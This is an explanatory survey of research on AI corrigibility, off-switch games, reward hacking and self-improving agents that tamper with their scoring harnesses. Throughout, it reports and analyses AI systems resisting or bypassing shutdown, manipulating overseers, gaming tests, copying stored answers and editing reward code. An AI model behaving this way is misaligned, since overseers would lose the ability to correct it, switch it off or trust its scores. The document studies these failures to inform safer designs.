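A weak machine with a badly stated goal does little harm, so the standard model worked well for decades. The danger grows as the machine becomes more capable. Russell's usual example is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too.

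Russell returned to the subject in October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, tests had shown the model to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. In InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview, Russell calls perfect alignment unattainable. He also thinks it is a mistake to assume that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

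Russell's alternative is a machine that tries to give people what they want while remaining unsure what that is. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, worked out why such a machine might let people switch it off. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the person in charge; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

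Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | – | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person allows the action only if it is good. The robot's objective is for the person to do well, and the person has information that the robot lacks, so the robot has a reason to wait without a special rule about obedience or a goal of being switched off.

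If *U* is the value of the action, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = min{*E*[*U* | *U* > 0] × *P*(*U* > 0), *E*[−*U* | *U* < 0] × *P*(*U* < 0)}

The first term is the advantage of waiting over switching off, and the second is its advantage over acting at once. In the example they are 6 and 8, so Δ = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the person chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. If the robot is certain the action is good, the second term is zero, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

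The person's choice also has to carry information about the action's value. If lightning tripped the switch half the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

### People who make mistakes

Real people judge imperfectly, but better than chance. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision one time in five. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2, which is still the best option.

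If the robot is more confident and gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9, acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = 6.8. So the robot bypasses the person, even though the person is no less reliable than before.

Sometimes we wouldn't want a robot to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

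Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more doubtful than the evidence warrants, to keep it deferential, makes it less useful because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### When the machine has learned enough

The off-switch game assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "fully updated deference", in which the robot defers only while it has something left to learn from people.

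In the example with the fallible person, waiting was worth 3.2. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch and study the person for a month, which lowers the payoff by 1. It would then know whether the action was good and would act only if it was. This is worth 6 − 1 = 5, which is more than waiting, so the robot disables the switch.

If the robot's beliefs are sound, the person is better off too, with 5 instead of 3.2. Problems arise when the truth isn't among the possibilities the robot considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has reason to learn which colour people prefer, but nothing it learns will make it reconsider making paperclips.

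Defenders of Russell's approach reply that the fault here is in the machine's starting beliefs. A machine that gave some probability to what people really want could learn it from the evidence, and would stop deferring only when deference was no longer necessary. This is a fair answer to the claim that uncertainty is useless, but it is less reassuring about the off switch, because people want an off switch mainly for cases where a designer has made a mistake.

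Carey (2017) gives an example of such a mistake in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal version of Russell's proposal. In the example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The machine doesn't know which, but a person does and can recommend an action. However, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the machine believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

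The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it calculates an expected gain either way. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, the result is −50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the game can ever yield.

Carey then tries several ways of adding a shutdown command:

| Design | What the faulty machine does | Best average result for the person |
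|---|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to obey | Ignores the command, since it expects at least 2 from carrying on and nothing from shutting down | Below 0 |
| The machine always obeys the command | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the machine can avoid the place where the command works | Avoids that place | Below 0 |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a machine with no fault | 0 |
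| The same, with a reward equal to what the machine expects from carrying on | Depends on whether avoiding the command brings a tiny cost or a tiny benefit | 0.9 or below 0 |

The tiny benefit in the last row could be, for example, another use for the button's parts. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, and that the rest of the machine should have no incentive to remove that module, even if the machine's beliefs and objective are wrong.

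Later work also attaches conditions to deference. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine of Russell's kind will obey shutdown requests under four conditions, including that people never ask for shutdown unless they need it and that the machine knows what they have observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that can switch themselves off and rewire their own rewards. It proves that no single reward function can make every such agent fully "corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction. It proposes a ranked list of objectives with safety first, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh safety.

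That remedy doesn't require an objective that changes, since a designer could write the ranked list once and never revise it. These results count against a machine that relies entirely on one objective that may contain an error.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Even a correct objective may fail when the agent's model of the world changes. The objective refers to things in that model, and a capable agent replaces the model as it learns. The new model may not contain those things. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model.

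In one example, an agent believes in classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum mechanics. Atoms aren't clearly defined objects in its new model and may not appear in it at all. The goal is unchanged, but the agent can no longer work out which situations satisfy it.

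de Blanc's other example is small enough to solve. An agent thinks that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a function *φ* that matches each place in the new model to places in the old one, using probabilities where the match is uncertain. The value of a new place *s* is then the average value of the old places it corresponds to:

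*U*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*o* | *s*) × *U*<sub>old</sub>(*o*)

where the sum runs over the old places *o*. A program searches for the *φ*, and a second function in the other direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. It found this match:

| Place in the five-place corridor | Place in the four-place corridor |
|---|---|
| First (left end) | First |
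| Second | Second |
| Third | Second or third, with about equal probability |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth |

The right end of the new corridor gets a value of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, which seems correct. But if the original goal had been to stand in the second place, the same table would give the new second place a value of 1 and the middle of the corridor about a half. That half comes from the way the program matched the two models, not from anyone's decision that the middle was half as good.

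Even the successful case involves a choice. "The right-hand end" and "three steps from the left-hand end" described the same place in the old corridor but describe different places in the new one, and the original goal doesn't determine which description mattered. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a limited number of states and needs too much computation for large ones.

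One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and an agent may learn to manipulate it.

People also revise their understanding of the world without losing all their goals, and a language-model agent may be able to do something similar. Suppose an agent is instructed to "never delete a user's files", and its owner moves it to a system that stores data as database records instead of files. A sensible model would protect the records. But that protection would depend on the model's interpretation as well as the wording, so two versions with identical instructions could treat the same record differently, and a designer who checked only that the instruction was still there would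 miss the difference.

An external test is less affected by changes in the agent's beliefs, since `score.py` counts correct answers the same way whatever the agent believes about programs. The test can still lose its meaning if the world changes. For example, a website might count signups because each one used to represent an interested person. If most visitors are now software agents, the count no longer shows how many people are interested.

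### Freezing a moral mistake

The philosopher William MacAskill worries about an objective whose meaning never changes. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he uses the term "value lock-in" for one set of values coming to dominate and then persisting for an extremely long time. Slavery, for example, was widely practiced and accepted for thousands of years, and most of the people who accepted it didn't think they were making a mistake. We probably make moral errors of that size too, and a fixed objective could preserve them.

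Human values have changed partly because people died and their successors disagreed with them. But software can be copied indefinitely, and an agent that judges every proposed new goal by its current goal has a reason to keep the current one. If the builders of a powerful AI system had accepted slavery and fixed their values in its objective, the system might have kept enforcing slavery long after everyone else had turned against it.

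Dale and Saad raise a further doubt in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped our moral attitudes according to whether they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which doesn't guarantee that they are true. Nearly everyone may therefore share some of the same errors, and a survey of human opinion wouldn't reveal them. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which a system gives weight to several moral views instead of committing to one.

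If freezing values is a mistake, the system needs some way to revise them that isn't arbitrary. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed one called "coherent extrapolated volition". Under this proposal, a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and only where those improved wishes agree. For example, if you want a diamond and ask for box A when the diamond is in box B, there is a sense in which you want box B, because you would ask for it if you knew more.

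Under this rule, an AI built by slaveholders would try to work out what they and everyone else would want if they learned more and thought longer, so it wouldn't necessarily defend slavery. Perhaps they would all reject slavery, but the rule doesn't guarantee this, because some might use the extra thought to find better excuses for it.

The rule for revising values would also be fixed, at least to begin with. Someone has to decide whose wishes count, what it means to know more and how much agreement is enough, and different decisions could lead to very different futures. MacAskill accepts a version of this point, that a society may have to lock in certain institutions, such as those that protect open debate, to avoid locking in one set of values. Both proposals let the conclusions change while protecting the procedure for reaching them.

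A critic of lock-in seems to need some standard for good revisions, because without one there is no basis for calling a change of values an improvement. When Liang and colleagues let coding agents edit their own values, they could use a score to check whether the changes had helped. There is no such score for moral values, and Lotfi and colleagues make the same point about safety. Whether a program plays chess well is a matter of fact, but people have to settle by deliberation what counts as a safe or aligned system.

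### Content, certainty and control

The four arguments would lead a designer to change different things.

| Argument | Against unchanging content? | Against the agent's certainty? | Against external control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-endedness | Yes, for the goal that steers the search | No | No. People choose the measure of novelty and recognise success |
| Misspecification | Only where the content is wrong | Yes | No. The aim is to keep the off switch working |
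| Changed meaning | Yes. An unchanged formula can come to mean something else | Partly. The agent may be wrong about what its goal refers to | No |
| Moral error | Yes | Yes. An agent certain of its values would resist correction | Only if the people in control refuse to reconsider |

None of these four arguments shows that an agent should set the criterion that decides whether it survives. A designer could accept all of them and still run `score.py` on a separate machine, as long as someone periodically reviews the script and is free to change it.

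The more serious threat to external control is that the off-switch game favours deference only while people judge well enough. If the person's verdict is no better than a coin toss, the robot that is 90% confident has an expected payoff of 7 if it acts at once and 3.5 if it waits. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer doubts that people would understand a self-improving AI's decisions well enough to give useful feedback, and compares asking them to asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or Turkey. Hughes and colleagues see the same danger in open-ended systems, whose products may become too complex for people to follow.

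But the robot calculates those figures from its own beliefs, including its belief about how often people are wrong. Carey's faulty machine expects the risky action to turn out well in every case, so it must treat the person's advice against that action as a mistake. A machine with better judgment than its supervisors and a machine with an error as small as a misplaced plus sign would both conclude that they should ignore the switch, and neither could tell from its own calculations which it was.

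## The argument that safety needs an external, unchanging objective

If a machine can't tell from its own calculations whether it should overrule people, something outside it has to decide. The argument for an external, unchanging objective has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A self-improving system amplifies whatever its selection rule rewards.
2. If the system can alter the criterion behind that rule, the criterion will drift towards whatever is easy to satisfy.
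3. People can compare versions only under a common standard.
4. People can correct a system only by a standard that it doesn't control.
5. Therefore, some criterion must stay fixed and outside the system.

The conclusion is that the criterion must be external and must never change. The premises support the first requirement much better than the second.

### Goodhart's law

Scores don't always measure what people want, which makes the first premise less reassuring. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

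*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen. Suppose a company scores a coding agent by how many bug reports it closes each day.

- Regressional: the score and the goal are imperfectly related, so the top-scoring version owes part of its score to luck or to something other than skill.
- Extremal: the relation holds only in the ordinary range. An agent that closes 12 reports a day is probably better than one that closes ten, but one that closes 500 is probably not fixing bugs.
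- Causal: raising the score doesn't bring about the goal. Well-run projects may close many reports, but closing reports without fixing anything doesn't make a project well run.
- Adversarial: the agent learns how the score works and exploits it, for instance by filing trivial reports and then closing them.

A small example shows how selection makes the problem grow. An agent starts with a score of 50 and a true quality of 50. In each round it proposes two edits. The sound edit adds 3 to both numbers. The showy edit adds 5 to the score and subtracts 1 from true quality. In one version, the runner keeps whichever edit scores higher. In the other, a programmer first measures true quality and rejects any edit that lowers it.

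| After round | Score only: score | Score only: quality | With quality check: score | With quality check: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 55 | 49 | 53 | 53 |
| 5 | 75 | 45 | 65 | 65 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 80 |

Anyone who saw only the final scores would choose the agent with half the quality.

Checking quality less often helps less. Suppose the programmer measures it only after rounds five and ten, and restores the last approved version if it has fallen. The programmer undoes five showy edits at the first check, the loop repeats them, and the programmer undoes them again at the second. The agent ends where it began, at 50 and 50. If the programmer also bans showy edits after the first check, the agent ends at 65 and 65.

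The harm also depends on edits competing with each other. If the agent proposed one edit per round, alternating between the two kinds, and the runner kept every edit that raised the score, the agent would end with a score of 90 and a quality of 60. Quality would still rise, though more slowly than the score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of strong selection depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10. If the measure is never off by more than 2, a version that scores 11 must have a quality of at least 9. But if one version in a thousand gets an undeserved 50 points, the top scorers in a large search will all be such versions, whatever their quality. They call the law weak when further optimisation doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. *The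 Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case in which the measure stays informative throughout, so the failure isn't automatic.

Reward hacking is common in language-model training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews evidence that, as training continues, the score from an imperfect judge keeps rising while the quality of the answers levels off and then falls. One cause is that people tend to rate longer answers more highly, so models learn to pad their answers.

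Selection can also amplify good traits that it does not directly target. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the loop chose each new agent by its results on data that the agent never saw. The researchers separately tested the agents on speeding up code for graphics chips, and compared each speedup in an isolated test with the speedup when the code ran inside real model training. The share of cases in which agents gamed the isolated test fell from 55% to 32%, although the loop never measured this. Scoring on unseen data probably penalised tricks that worked only on visible tests. The result comes from one series of agents and 38 cases, so it may not hold elsewhere.

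### What being external cannot repair

In the score-only run, the agent couldn't change the scoring and nobody else did, yet quality fell every round. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* distinguishes an evaluator that drifts from one that is fixed but biased, and locking the evaluator prevents drift but does not correct bias.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that quality can fall even when the checker always gets the score right. For example, suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with a time limit. The first agent solves all ten, but too slowly, so it scores zero. Each new version answers one more task instantly and gives up on another. After five rounds, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the agent can solve only five of the tasks. The checker correctly approves a higher score each time, and no version tries to deceive it.

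Running the benchmark occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The paper leaves open how quickly losses could build up if the agent adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

An agent can also exploit a test without changing it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early runs in which agents copied stored answers they had found. These runs all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The test revealed the cheating because it happened to include a case that no honest agent could pass.

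Hiding the test makes gaming harder but doesn't stop it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) warn in *Corrigibility* that an agent with a different objective may behave as its programmers want until they can no longer correct it.

### Whether an editable criterion drifts

If the second premise is right, agents will corrupt whatever part of the measurement they can reach. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to search the published records of five systems for evidence of this. They defined tampering as any edit that undermines how the system runs, measures, records or selects versions, whatever its purpose and whether or not it raises a score.

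It reported tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of Hyperagents' rounds. The best agents at the end of these runs contained an average of 3.5 and 5.2 such edits, respectively, some made in the first ten rounds. So the marker-removal run was probably not an isolated case.

The exact rates are hard to interpret. In a trial with planted edits, the model caught 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. The share of tampering it caught varied with the design of the system, and was only 18.3% in AFlow, which searches for better ways to arrange an agent's steps. If errors were independent, a 6.3% false alarm rate would give a round with ten harmless edits and no tampering a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the planted harmless edits closely resembled the tampering.

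An agent with access to its scoring script doesn't always sabotage it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, one task's scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The final agent included a patch that fixed this. But the repair could also raise the agent's score, so it doesn't show that the agent would leave a working script alone.

A criterion can also drift while its wording stays the same, because a changing judge may apply the words differently. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring this by having the judge score a fixed set of answers at the start and again at a later time *t*:

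drift = 1 − corr(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>t</sub> are the two sets of scores, and corr is the correlation between them. If five answers first score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and later 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the correlation is 0.8 and the drift is 0.2. But if the judge adds one point to every score, the correlation is 1 and the drift is zero. The formula therefore misses a judge that becomes more lenient towards every answer, which is one form of the drift that the second premise predicts. Comparing the average scores as well would detect this.

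In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues documented language models modifying the code that computed their reward. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic's study of November 2025 found that learning to "reward hack", or exploit the training reward instead of doing the task, could lead to broader misalignment in some evaluations, and that certain mitigations reduced the effect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently found that models that learned to reward hack became more broadly misaligned, while those that never learned to did not. A criterion that is easy to exploit may therefore make a model more broadly misaligned as well as inflate its score.

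The second premise is a tendency with exceptions, since DUET's graders improved without a fixed reference to guide their revisions. It is still a good reason to keep the evaluator and its inputs out of the agent's reach. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cautions that isolation and encryption probably won't hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so it also looks for designs that remove the incentive to tamper, such as agents that judge any new reward function by their current one.

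### When a program that passed becomes unsafe

The third premise is true of any single comparison, but two versions need a common standard only when someone compares them. If the standard changes, people can rescore the old versions with the new one.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that had to check whether an action was authorised before taking it. Each series of edits began with a correct program that checked permission on every request. The models tried to make it cheaper to run without breaking the rules. One way to save money was to remember that a user had permission and check again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. Programs with this shortcut could pass every test.

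After four rounds of edits, the researchers changed one task so that a user's permission could depend on a grant from someone else. Withdrawing that grant removed the user's permission but left the token's version number unchanged. A program with the shortcut would keep acting without authorisation.

Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended not to complete permitted work. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did every unedited founder.

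The researchers then ran 48 histories using components from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and updating its archive. Half the comparison used the scores that programs had earned before the change, while the other half rescored the stored programs under the new conditions. The table shows the programs selected after 60 edits.

| Scores used | Unsafe | Fully correct | Unsafe on independent tests |
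|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

Whenever an unsafe program stayed in use, the archive also contained a correct one. Updating the scores was enough to select the correct program, before the editor wrote any new code. The three failures on independent tests show that even up-to-date scores are unreliable when the tests used to compute them are inadequate.

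Safety also depended on which program the system rechecked. In the 72 histories of the first experiment, rechecking only the program that supplied the next edit left 22 unsafe programs in use at the end, while rechecking the program that would run left none.

Detecting a failure didn't always lead to a safe program. Many loops keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails. In a separate experiment with fixed rules, the current program and both proposals failed in 14 cases. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one running in all 14, while returning to the founder restored safety each time. If the rules change, an old program would need to be checked again before it could serve as a fallback. If no program passes, the system can pause.

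Programs could still improve under these safeguards. In the main study, full checking produced correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the starting programs, not counting the cost of the checks. Zhang and colleagues used small authorisation tasks, correct starting programs and rules supplied from outside, so a system with a faulty starting program or faulty tests might not recover as well.

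The third premise therefore supports a shared standard that is kept up to date. Keeping the tests unchanged would have been dangerous here, because the unsafe programs still passed the old ones.

### Replacing a stale test

Tests can become unreliable even when the rules stay the same, because the agent's behaviour changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a case in which 91% of the later attempts that a saved verifier passed were failures. Ren and colleagues recommend hidden tasks, or tasks written after the model's training data ends. They also recommend tracking whether new versions fail tasks that earlier versions could solve, and whether they break more safety rules, since a rising average score can hide both.

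Newer judgments can also help during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes research in which developers repeatedly retrained the judge on new human feedback. Scores then diverged from quality more slowly, although each round of retraining helped less than the one before.

Changing the test breaks the series of scores, but running one version on both tests can reconnect it. Suppose version 12 scores 90 on the old test and 60 on a harder new one. If version 13 scores 68 on the new test, it has improved by eight points, even though 68 is lower than 90. The designer can eventually drop the old test, but needs to keep version 12 to run it on the new one.

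### Correcting a system that could refuse

The fourth premise is about power. If a system decides what counts as an error, people can report errors but can't make the system treat them as errors. Soares and colleagues asked whether a system might accept correction even if it had the power to refuse. They call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction, which includes at least four things:

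1. It lets its programmers change it or switch it off, and preferably helps them.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

The fourth is especially important for self-improving systems, because an agent could obey its own off switch and still prevent correction by writing a successor without one.

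Soares and colleagues studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job well. The obvious approach of rewarding the agent for shutting down when asked depends critically on the size of the reward.

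Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90% by working in a way that is worth only 9. The table shows its expected utility.

| Reward for shutting down | Work normally | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
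| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets a reward of 2 for being switched off, it interferes to stay on. If it gets 20, it tries to get itself switched off, perhaps by alarming its programmers. A reward of 10 makes it indifferent to the button, so it works normally.

Matching the reward to the value of continuing solves only part of the problem. Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that this gives the agent a reason to manipulate its own beliefs so that it expects high utility just before a shutdown. It also doesn't stop the agent from building other agents that refuse correction. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements.

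Hudson proposes a different method, which starts by letting the agent refuse any change to its goal without penalty. Suppose its task is worth 10 and disabling the channel used to change its goal would reduce its reward by 1. The agent has no reason to disable the channel, since it can simply refuse. Hudson then rewards each action by what it would have been worth if the agent had refused all changes, and adds a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting them. Doing the task and accepting changes now gives a reward of 10.1, compared with 10 for doing the task and refusing, and at most 9.1 for disabling the channel. The agent considers only its immediate reward, so it ignores any future loss from having a new goal.

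Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value preventing changes for its own sake. But the method doesn't strictly discourage the agent from blocking changes when doing so has no downside for it, so designers have to ensure that disrupting the channel does have one. Hudson has tested the method in two grid worlds, which are far simpler than the setting of a language-model agent that rewrites its own code.

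The fourth premise is therefore too strong as a claim about every possible system. People could correct a fully corrigible agent even if it controlled the standard. But nobody has shown how to build a capable agent that is reliably corrigible, so for current systems it is safer to keep the standard where they can't change it.

### Fixed content or outside authority

The premises support a weaker conclusion, that the authority to change the criterion must stay outside the system, though the criterion itself may change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends a similar rule, that no changeable part of a system should both propose a change and judge it. Under this rule, the coding agent could suggest a new `score.py`, but the programmer would decide whether to adopt it and, if so, rescore every stored version.

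Hudson gives three reasons why developers may need to change an agent's goal: they specified it wrongly, the agent learned the wrong lesson from its training examples, or their own preferences changed. The same reasons apply to an external criterion, and forbidding all changes to it would rule out a remedy in each case.

Corrigibility also separates content from authority. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a corrigible agent as one that won't resist when authorised parties change its goals and constraints. Corrigibility depends on what the agent has reason to do, whereas outside authority depends on permissions. A coding agent that can't write to `score.py` is under outside authority even if it would sabotage the script if it could. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to rely on such restrictions alone, because a more capable agent may find a way round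 them.

Ren and colleagues object on practical grounds that any reliance on human oversight compromises the "self" in self-improvement. The weaker claim requires less oversight than this suggests, because people only have to approve changes to the standard, while a program can apply the current standard to thousands of versions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* also notes that its limits on automatic checkers don't apply to a checker that consults a person. Human judgment could therefore help, but this doesn't show that people will judge well.

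A defender of unchanging content can reply that if people can change the criterion, the agent might persuade them to do so, even if it has no permission to edit the criterion itself. A criterion that nobody can change avoids this danger, but it preserves every mistake in the original and becomes outdated. Having someone else test each proposed script on cases the agent didn't choose would reduce the risk while still allowing the criterion to change.

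Delegation is a harder problem for the weaker claim. A programmer who has approved forty good proposals in a row may decide to let the agent approve the next one itself. That change is legitimate because an authorised person made it, but it ends external authority over the agent's criterion. To rule it out, the designers would have to fix at least one rule permanently: nobody may give the system the power to approve changes to its own criterion.
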